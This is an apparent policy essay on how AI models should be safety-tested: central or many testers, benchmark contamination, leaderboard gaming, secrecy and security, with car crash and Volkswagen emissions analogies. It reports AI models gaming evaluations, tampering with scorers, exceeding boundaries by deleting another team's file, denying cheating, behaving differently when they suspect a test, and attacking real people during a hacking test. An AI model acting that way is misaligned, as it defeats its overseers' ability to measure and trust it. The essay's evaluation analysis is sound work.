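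The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have fixed them, and each extra tester is another place it could leak from. But UK AISI had already found serious weaknesses in both companies' safeguards, so testing without it could miss problems it would have caught. If the British result arrives only after the model is on sale, it can't affect the decision to release it, even if it contradicts the American result.

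The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had reversed the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the Telegraph's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. Butcher calls the original decision an order, whereas the September reports describe a request. None of these accounts mentions a formal agreement on who tests first, so the White House could presumably make the same request about a later model.

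## Which arrangement keeps tests secret and hard to game?

Two testers can agree on a model's score and both be wrong if the model was trained on the test questions or answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it raises the model's score without making the model more capable.

If someone posts a test online, developers will probably collect it along with the rest of the web. Deleting the original won't help much if other people have already copied questions into papers, forum posts and code repositories. A developer that tries to filter out the test may also miss reworded copies. Even an unpublished test can leak when testers use it, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers. This is why UK AISI asks developers not to log its tests.

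Contamination is hard to recognise from the score alone. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. But the test may also have become easy because the models improved.

### How much a leak changes the score

Suppose a model can really solve a share *s* of the questions in a test, and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of them. If the memorised questions are a random selection, the model gets all of those right and solves a share *s* of the rest. Its observed score is therefore:

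*c* + (1 − *c*)*s* = *s* + *c*(1 − *s*)

A model with a true score of 40% that has memorised a fifth of the test will score 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 52%. It will look slightly better than an uncontaminated model with a true score of 50%.

The same leak adds 18 points to the score of a model that can solve 10% of the questions, but 2 points to the score of one that can solve 90%. Leaks therefore help weak models most and make the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

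A developer may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. If it trained the model to fail the leaked fifth of the questions, a true score of 40% would appear as 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. The score would be 52% if the developer had instead trained the model to answer all of those questions correctly. A regulator who knew about the leak but not about the training wouldn't know whether to adjust the score up or down.

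Testers could calculate the true score if they knew *c*, but they almost never do. They can instead keep some answers from the developer and check whether the model does worse on those questions.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has done this with FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. One of the companies it was testing had paid for the benchmark, which gave Epoch a particular reason to do so.

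When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch had said that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch could not disclose OpenAI's funding until the day of the o3 announcement, and one of Epoch's contractors complained online that the mathematicians who contributed problems had not been told about the funding.

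Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, Epoch also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material in training.

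A verbal promise is weak protection for a test that can affect a company's reputation, but later results give no clear sign that OpenAI broke its promise. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its performance on problems whose solutions Epoch withheld.

| Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch held them back |
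|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% (237 problems) | 42% (53 problems) |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% (28 problems) | 55% (20 problems) |

The gaps in the two rows go in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. If memorisation explained the whole gap in the first row, the formula above would imply that the model had memorised about 17% of the exposed problems. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them came from the held-out set.

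These comparisons make large-scale memorisation unlikely, but they could easily miss a modest leak. With 53 held-out problems, a gap in Tiers 1–3 of less than about 15 points could plausibly be due to chance. Detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly 770 held-out problems and as many exposed ones, which would be very expensive because an expert mathematician has to write each one.

GPT-5.4 Pro also solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed, and keeping the problem secret would not have prevented the shortcut.

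Secrecy may also have let mistakes survive. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a new version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The comparisons above used the old version. Epoch has made only twelve problems public, so few outsiders could have found the errors. A government's secret answer key for a chemical weapons test could have a similar error rate, and even fewer people could check it.

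### Choosing the best of many attempts

A developer can also get a misleading score on a test it has never seen by taking the test many times and reporting the best result.

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. With two versions the average boost is about 1 point, and with 27 it's about 4. The boost grows slowly with the number of versions but in direct proportion to the noise, so picking the best score inflates results most on small tests, where scores are noisiest.

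Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could do this on Chatbot Arena, then the most influential ranking of chatbots. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot. A chatbot with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

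In early 2025, before Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 private versions of its models on the site and Google had ten. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. The paper discloses that Singh and several co-authors had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

They also tried the method themselves, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

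In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed how much this matters. It said the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also criticised a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the size of the effect depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after testing 50 versions, falling towards zero as new votes came in.

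LMArena seems right about the simulation, since an 11-point boost would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to only about 52%. But overlapping margins of error don't invalidate the complaint, because a developer that publishes only its best score is exploiting random variation. A small boost can also change a model's rank when four models are within 17 points of each other.

Private testing also gave developers data, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt visitors send it. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one version to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained a model on different amounts of leaderboard data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions similar to those on the leaderboard. Raising the share of leaderboard data in training from zero to 70% increased the model's win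 rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the real leaderboard. The result is still fairly good evidence that a model can get better at a kind of test without getting much better at anything else. Replacing leaked questions with similar ones would not prevent this.

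Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several private versions. But Arena now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. It also removes a model that got a score through early access if the released version differs.

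Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, because a version that was lucky the first time is no more likely than any other to be lucky the second time. But a developer can still choose the version that appeals most to Arena's voters, which may not be the most capable one.

The same problem could arise in safety testing without a leaderboard. A developer could hire five evaluators and publish only the most favourable report. A national centre that ran every test would know how many attempts the developer had made, although it might agree to keep the number confidential.

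### How a secret test wears out

Arena can remove the effect of luck because its visitors keep writing new prompts. A secret test usually has a fixed set of questions, so testers reuse them, and the developer learns something about the test from every score the testers report.

In an extreme case, a secret test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a developer can submit a list of answers and learn how many were right. The developer could change one answer at a time and see whether the score went up or down. After 101 submissions, it would know the whole answer key without having read any of the questions.

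Safety testers run the model themselves, so a developer usually can't attack a test this directly. But a slower version can happen even if everyone is honest. The developer adjusts its model, gets a score, keeps the adjustment if the score went up, and repeats. Some adjustments improve the model, while others just happen to suit those particular questions. After dozens of rounds, the score may have risen much more than the model's ability. The tester needs new questions to detect this, because the final model still suits the old ones.

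Testers have four main ways to slow the wear.

| Remedy | Why it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how often a developer can submit a model | The developer has fewer chances to pick a lucky version or adjust to the test | It gets less help in fixing real problems, and it may simply go to another tester |
| Give coarse feedback, such as pass or fail | Each result reveals less about the questions | The developer may not learn what went wrong |
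| Rotate the questions | A leaked question soon drops out of the test | New questions may be harder, so testers must run some models on both sets to compare them |
| Write new questions for each model | The model can't have memorised them | Experts have to write every test, and scores are hard to compare over time |

Coarse feedback can reveal much less about a test. An exact score on a 100-question test has 101 possible values, so it can carry nearly seven times as much information as a pass or fail. But coarse feedback also makes results harder to compare. If testers publish a score at each of several computing budgets, other testers can interpret the result better, and the developer learns more about the test.

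Another option is to build a test without an answer key. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a new cyber range with no deliberately planted way in. The model has to find a real weakness, so the institute has no planted solution that could leak. However, both OpenAI models in the title solved it, and the records of their attacks now contain working solutions that the institute has to protect like an answer key.

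Epoch AI does something similar with mathematics. Its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems consists of questions nobody had solved when Epoch chose them, and a computer program checks any proposed solution. Each solved problem leaves one fewer for testing. Epoch charges to use the checking programs, which helps pay for new problems, and it promises to offer access uniformly and never exclusively, unlike in its earlier deal with OpenAI.

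Tests like these are possible only when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. That's often true of hacking, where it is usually obvious whether the attacker got in, but rarely true of advice about making a chemical weapon, where checking the answer could itself be dangerous.

### When the model cheats

Even when a developer does everything right, a score can be misleading because of reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the scoring system without doing the task as intended. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a test.

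UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that all five models in a study of hacking tasks cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. A tester who doesn't notice the cheating may credit a model with an ability it never used. If the tester throws out every suspicious run, the score may be too low, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut available.

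Some models cheat far more than others. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on ordinary tasks that gave them a chance to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test had 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

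These are some of the results. Those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), and the rest come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
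| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. But Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a tester can't always predict how often a model cheats from who made it. Nor can a tester apply the same correction to every model's score.

Gray Swan is a private company, but its comparison has one of the main benefits of centralized testing because all the models took the same test. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether they would have counted the same actions as cheating.

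Detecting cheating usually requires a person or an AI judge to read through what the model did, and either can miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a method that plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can automatically detect when a model takes one. Efroni has published all the test environments and records of the models' attempts, so other testers can check the work, but developers can also train their models to avoid those particular shortcuts. Testers could then use the public method to plant their own secret shortcuts.

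### When the model recognises the test

A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the model detected the test. It might behave well only while being tested, as some diesel cars ran cleanly only in the laboratory.

Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It didn't necessarily behave differently in all of those cases, because a careful model might consider the possibility and then do what it would have done anyway.

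Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge looked for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such signs in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2's automated behaviour audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

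cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that, readers don't know how far to discount a good result. If a model behaved safely in 95% of tests, it might do just as well in real use or much worse.

Bad results are easier to interpret. During a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model that wrongly assumes it's in a test can do real damage, so the paper recommends treating bad behaviour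 as important evidence even when the model seems to think that everything is a simulation.

Models might learn to recognise the test environment of a single national centre, and using many different environments might prevent this. This is a plausible argument against a single centre, but nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether models recognise one familiar environment more often than many varied ones.

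The indirect evidence is mixed. Evaluation awareness rose about tenfold during the training run that Hobbhahn described. This could happen if models learn the look of test environments during training, or if they simply become better at noticing things. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points to a different cause, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, which can reveal that a model is being tested. In that case, one very realistic environment might be harder to recognise than ten crude ones.

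Models may also recognise a test environment they have seen before. They could learn a lot about Inspect from its public code and documentation, but much less about a secret national range unless developers logged the tests or built copies to practise on. Tests from ten testers who all use Inspect might therefore be easier to recognise than tests from one centre with its own private software. The government institutes could check this by running the same scenarios in one standard environment and in several built by different teams, then repeating the experiment with newer models.

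Testers can also avoid artificial environments. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, as well as giving them fixed tests. Real work contains fewer false details for a model to detect, although it may still detect the monitoring. This favours testing at the developer, since a national centre can't observe a company's internal work without extensive access.

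### One secret test or many?

To compare the arrangements, suppose every organisation that holds secret questions has a 5% chance of leaking them each year, independently of the others.

- If one centre holds one test, there is a 5% chance of a leak, and a leak makes every comparison between models suspect.
- If ten testers each hold a different test, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test leaks, but each leak spoils only a tenth of the tests.
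- If ten testers all hold the same test, there is about a 40% chance of a leak that spoils every comparison.

The 5% figure is invented, and a well-funded centre would probably leak less often than a small non-profit. But the calculation suggests that sending one secret test to many sites is the worst choice for secrecy, even though it would make results easy to compare. Federated testers would do better to share software and methods while each keeps its own questions.

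The testers would then have ten different scales, so a score of 60% from one tester might mean the same as 40% from another. One solution is a small common test that every model takes once, at a single well-guarded site. The common test would link the scales and could also help detect leaks. If a model did unusually well on one tester's questions but not on the common ones, that tester would have reason to suspect a leak. But a small common test would catch only large leaks, as FrontierMath's held-out problems illustrate.

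Having many testers also helps guard against cheating. A model that has learned to exploit one scoring program may fail to exploit another, and testers who compare results could notice the difference. A national centre could get some of the same benefit by having several teams build separate tests, but it would have to pay for what might look like duplicated work.

Neither arrangement prevents selective reporting unless developers have to register each attempt before they know the score and testers have to publish the number of attempts. A national centre could easily keep such a register. Separate testers would need to share one, and developers would have to agree not to use testers outside it. These requirements would probably do more against selective reporting than moving all the tests to one place, since Chatbot Arena was already a single shared test when Meta tested 27 private versions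 on it.

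## What car crash and emissions tests show

People who want outsiders to test AI models often compare this to car safety testing. In November 2026 an Associated Press story carried by ABC News contrasted AI testing with that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars with dummies and publishes the data. The Federation of American Scientists opens its clearinghouse proposal by saying that no consumers anywhere rely only on carmakers' own safety assessments.

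Outside testers produce the crash ratings car buyers see, but the law doesn't require outside testing. American carmakers certify their own cars, and the government doesn't have to crash-test a car before it goes on sale. Cars are still a useful comparison, partly because carmakers have long designed cars to do well on specific tests and, in one famous case, cheated on one.

### Who tests what

Federal law requires the manufacturer to certify that each vehicle meets federal safety standards. *49 USC 30115* (OpenJurist) forbids anyone to issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, they would have reason to know it was false. This self-certification doesn't require a crash test. According to SEMA, a trade body for makers of car parts, a manufacturer needs some reasonable basis for the certificate, which can include engineering analysis or computer simulation.

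NHTSA then checks a sample of vehicles, as it has since 1968, according to its *OVSC Mission*. Each year it buys selected vehicles from ordinary dealers and sends them to independent laboratories, which run all the compliance tests under contract. If a car seems to fail, the manufacturer can examine it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. A confirmed failure can lead to a recall or legal action.

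NHTSA gives the laboratories step-by-step procedures, which manufacturers can also read. But a car must meet the whole standard, and the procedures may leave parts of it out or set easier conditions. NHTSA therefore warns that a car built only to pass the described tests may still violate the law. An AI regulator could likewise publish sample tests while holding developers to a broader standard.

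The official star ratings are a separate programme that gives buyers information beyond what NHTSA says the law requires. The agency chooses the models, and contract laboratories again run the crash tests, according to the Data Rescue Project's *New Car Assessment Program*. *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says NHTSA picked models that it expected to sell well or that had new structures or safety equipment. For 2025 NHTSA selected only 37 models, but together with earlier results for models that hadn't changed significantly, these covered about 87% of new vehicles.

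The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, runs its own crash tests and publishes ratings. In Europe, the consumer programme Euro NCAP sets common tests and has accredited laboratories in several countries run them.

| Job | Who sets the test | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying that a car meets US safety standards | NHTSA writes the standards | The carmaker, by crash test, analysis or simulation |
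| Checking certified cars | NHTSA | Contract laboratories |
| US star ratings | NHTSA | Contract laboratories |
| IIHS ratings | IIHS | IIHS |
| Euro NCAP ratings | Euro NCAP | Accredited laboratories |

The American system has central standards and a central body that picks the cars, but many organisations do the testing. IIHS adds a second opinion that the government doesn't control.

### How ratings changed car design

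In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front. The test simulates clipping a tree, a pole or the corner of another car. The impact misses most of the car's main front structure, so a car that did well in older tests could do badly in this one.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by June 2016, and that nearly three-quarters of those vehicles earned a good rating afterwards. IIHS is describing the success of its own programme, and these figures count designs rather than lives saved. Still, so many manufacturers probably would not have reinforced the same part of the car if nobody had been rating it.

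IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because a car always has a driver but not always a passenger. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating on that side. The table also compares intrusion, which is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space around the occupants.

| Model | Passenger-side result | Structure compared with the driver's side |
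|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical, but the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same, but had substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same, but had substantially more intrusion |
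| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different; 10 inches more intrusion, and the door's hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different; 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

Ordinary variation between crashes could account for the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, and the supports for the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side of any car. Neither seems likely to explain a 13-inch gap. But the manufacturers hadn't necessarily deceived anyone, because IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars quickly.

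The most interesting result for AI testing comes from a spot check in which IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's front, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did well enough for a good rating, though the RAV4 had done worst in the small overlap test. Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who led the study, pointed out that manufacturers design many models for the global market. In countries where the driver sits on the right, testers run the moderate test on that side, so manufacturers have a reason to strengthen both sides. But Mueller said IIHS was the only organization running the small overlap test.

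Her explanation is plausible, though the sample is only two cars and manufacturers had had much longer to prepare for the moderate test. The explanation suggests that a second tester can improve a product just by testing it from another side. A single tester could get the same benefit by testing both sides itself. IIHS did eventually find the gap in its own test, four years after the test began.

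In October 2017 the IIHS launched an official passenger-side test. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) describes it as virtually identical to the original, except that it tests the other side of the car and uses an extra dummy. The midsize cars in this round did much better than the 2016 SUVs. "Clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention," Mueller said in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). She thought many of the cars had airbags designed for both the IIHS test and one the government was considering.

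IIHS also required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating for its top award for 2018. By April 2018, five of seven newly tested small SUVs had earned a good rating, according to FenderBender's *IIHS rates five small SUVs good* (2018). The 2016 study's one in seven came from a different round of tests, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that manufacturers could fix the weakness fairly quickly once somebody measured it.

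### How Volkswagen passed the official test

American emissions rules are stricter than self-certification. Every car on sale needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. Volkswagen got its certificates by installing software that recognised the official test.

In that test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the EPA's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the controls were much less effective.

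The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove the cars on five set routes through Californian cities, highways and hills, and measured the exhaust with a portable system carried in the car (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014).

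One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which can cause breathing problems, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times as much. But both Volkswagens passed the official test cycle in California's certification laboratory, where one emitted about half the limit and the other less than 40% of it. Thompson and colleagues compared their portable equipment with the laboratory's instruments, so measurement error was an unlikely explanation.

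Even a road test could have missed the problem. One of the Volkswagens averaged six times the emissions limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but its emissions fell below the limit on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on.

The researchers didn't accuse Volkswagen of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory didn't prove fraud, since European researchers had already found diesel cars emitting an average of 4 to 7 times the legal limits on certain routes. Someone had to question the manufacturer to establish the cause. The EPA and California investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report.

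The software was in about 590,000 American cars from model years 2009 to 2016, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

A week after the EPA accused Volkswagen, the agency began testing all 2015 and 2016 light diesel models with new procedures for detecting cheating software. According to an EPA announcement reposted by ScienceBlog, this testing led directly to a second set of accusations, over Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models with larger engines. Government laboratories in the United States and Canada did the testing, so they were able to catch the cheating once they stopped relying on the test Volkswagen expected. But the EPA changed its procedures only after outsiders had found a problem, about seven years after the first cars with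 the software went on sale.

### Road tests and spot checks

Europe was already moving towards road tests before the scandal. AECC's *Real Driving Emissions* dates the test procedure to May 2015, four months earlier. In October 2015, member states agreed on limits and a timetable. The road test would apply to new types of car from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019, according to DieselNet's *EU’s TCMV votes to adopt key elements to Real Driving Emissions test* (2015). Regulators also kept laboratory testing, but replaced the old test with a more realistic one (European Commission, 2017).

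The road limits were lenient. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, then the EU commissioner for industry, told a parliamentary inquiry that emissions of nitrogen oxides averaged about 400 milligrams per kilometre (*Bienkowska replies to EMIS Questions*). She said the new rules would allow 168 milligrams at first and 120 from 2020, which were still 110% and 50% above the laboratory limit. She justified the extra allowance partly on the grounds that road conditions vary. AI testers face a similar tradeoff, because realistic tests are harder to repeat exactly and so harder to compare.

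One road test can't cover all traffic and weather, so the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) emphasizes testing cars already in service. Since September 2020, each country has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, with at least a fifth of the checks on emissions, according to the Council of the European Union's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. A country that registers two million vehicles a year must check only 50, including 10 for emissions. The sample is small, but manufacturers can't know which cars will be in it, and fines can reach €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle.

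The same reform let the Commission test cars itself, while keeping the national testers. It paid for two new laboratories, according to Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect*. Manufacturers must also let outside checkers see the car's software protocols, as legalblog.ie's *Surveillance Vehicles [EU]* notes.

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) sets out the European Union's latest rules, known as Euro 7. They ban any design feature that makes a car comply during a test but not in normal driving. They also provide for on-board systems that monitor the exhaust during normal use, and for recognised third parties to check compliance. The new emission limits have applied to new types of cars and vans since November 29, 2026.

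### What AI testers could copy

An AI tester can imitate NHTSA's purchases from dealers by opening an ordinary account without telling the developer who is using it. This would help show whether the public gets the same model and safeguards that the official testers saw. Buying from dealers wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, though, because those cars contained the cheating software too. An ordinary account also gives only black-box access, and the tester can open one only after the model is released.

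The case for a second method is much stronger. Volkswagen had prepared for one known procedure, and several SUV makers had strengthened only one side of the car. Both weaknesses showed up when someone measured differently. A single organisation can use a second method itself, as the EPA's later tests showed, but it may see little reason to change a settled method until an outsider finds something odd.

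It may be harder to find out why an AI model behaves differently in tests than to detect that it does. Someone at Volkswagen had installed the software, so regulators could demand an explanation and get one. A model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know the cause. A ban like the one in Euro 7 would then be difficult to enforce, because there might be no separate feature to find and remove.

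AI models are also harder to check in normal use. A diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides whenever it runs, so a few hours of driving can reveal a large excess. A model might do something dangerous in only one task out of 10,000. A tester who sampled 1,000 tasks at random would then have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need roughly 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. Many of those tasks would involve customers' private data. The developer would probably have to do most of the monitoring, and outsiders would have to check how well it worked.

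### Where the comparison fails

NHTSA can reuse car ratings from earlier years because cars change slowly. A rating that lasts for years makes little sense for an AI model, because the developer may update the model within weeks of a test.

Crash testers also know much better than AI testers what they are measuring. They can fix the speed, the barrier and the dummy, and more intrusion into the cabin generally means worse injuries. AI testing has few methods this settled.

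The need for secrecy is perhaps the biggest difference between crash tests and AI safety tests. NHTSA publishes its test procedures and reports, which contain nothing dangerous for a criminal to learn. A carmaker that studies a crash test usually builds a car that is safer in that kind of crash, whereas a model that has memorised the answers to a test is no safer. Emissions tests are a closer parallel to AI testing than crash tests are, because software, unlike steel, can behave differently during a test.

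Developers who cite cars in defence of testing their own models would also need to accept the written federal standards, surprise checks and threat of recall on which American self-certification depends. West Virginia University could not have forced Volkswagen to explain the university's test results, but the EPA could, because Volkswagen needed EPA certificates to sell cars. No American agency issues such certificates for AI models, so an evaluator with an equally alarming result would have to rely on publicity, the courts or an exceptional government order.

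## Where are secret tests and unreleased models safer?

Crash testers can publish nearly everything they do, but AI testers hold material that outsiders shouldn't get. They have at least five things to lose:

- Questions and answer keys. A leak spoils the test, but experts can write a new one.
- Hazardous test content, such as a correct answer to a question about chemical weapons. It stays dangerous for as long as anyone has a copy.
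- Model weights. A thief could run the model without its filters, and the developer couldn't get the weights back.
- Results on unreleased models. These are valuable to competitors and investors, and an attacker could use them to decide which model to steal.
- Control of the model under test. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards and then ask it to attack something, so a mistake can harm people who have nothing to do with the test.

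In the best-documented security failures of 2026, the model being tested gained unauthorized access. The security argument for a national centre, however, is mostly about theft, since one site is easier to guard than a dozen.

### One site or ten?

Suppose every site holding secret test material has a 2% chance of a breach each year. This number is invented, like the 5% leak rate used earlier.

If ten sites each hold a full copy and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. To bring the overall chance down to 2%, each site would have to cut its own risk to about 0.2%.

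If each site instead holds a different tenth of the material, the ten sites together would lose an average of 10 × 2% × 1/10, or 2%, of the material each year, the same as a single site that holds everything. But each breach would expose only a tenth of the material, and a thief would need to break into all ten sites to get all of it.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing something in a year | Average share lost | Chance of losing everything |
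|---|---|---|---|
| One site holds everything | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten sites hold full copies | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Ten sites hold a different tenth each | 18% | 2% | About 1 in 10<sup>17</sup> |
| The same split, plus a 1% chance of a flaw that opens every site | 19% | 3% | 1% |

Splitting the material across ten sites suits ordinary test questions, because testers can replace a lost tenth, but it suits weapons material less well. The most dangerous page could be at any of the sites, so the 18% chance of losing something may matter more than the average loss. This is a reason to keep the most dangerous material in one place and to write as little of it as possible.

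The chance of losing everything is tiny only if breaches are independent, which they aren't if all ten sites share software with the same flaw. The last row of the table adds a 1% yearly chance of such a flaw. This hardly changes the chance of losing something, but it raises the chance of losing everything from practically zero to half that of the single site. Sites may also share a cloud provider or a contractor, and one hostile state could attack all of them.

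The assumption that every site has the same 2% risk is also unrealistic, since a national centre could afford better security but would also attract more skilled thieves. The Congressional Research Service warns that Executive Order 14409 could make federal systems a target by concentrating sensitive model details and cyber threat data in them. The classified hacking benchmark would presumably make them a more attractive target.

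Unlike test questions, model weights can't be split among testers, because anyone who runs a model on their own computers needs all of its weights. The developer keeps its own copy, so a government copy can only add to the risk. If the developer and the government each have a 2% chance of a breach, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights is about 4%.

A centre that held models from five companies could also lose all five in one break-in. If each company kept its own model, the chance of all five being stolen in a year would be about 1 in 300 million, again assuming independence. Considering only the risk of theft, centralizing therefore makes more sense for hazardous test material than for model weights.

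### The break-in at Hugging Face

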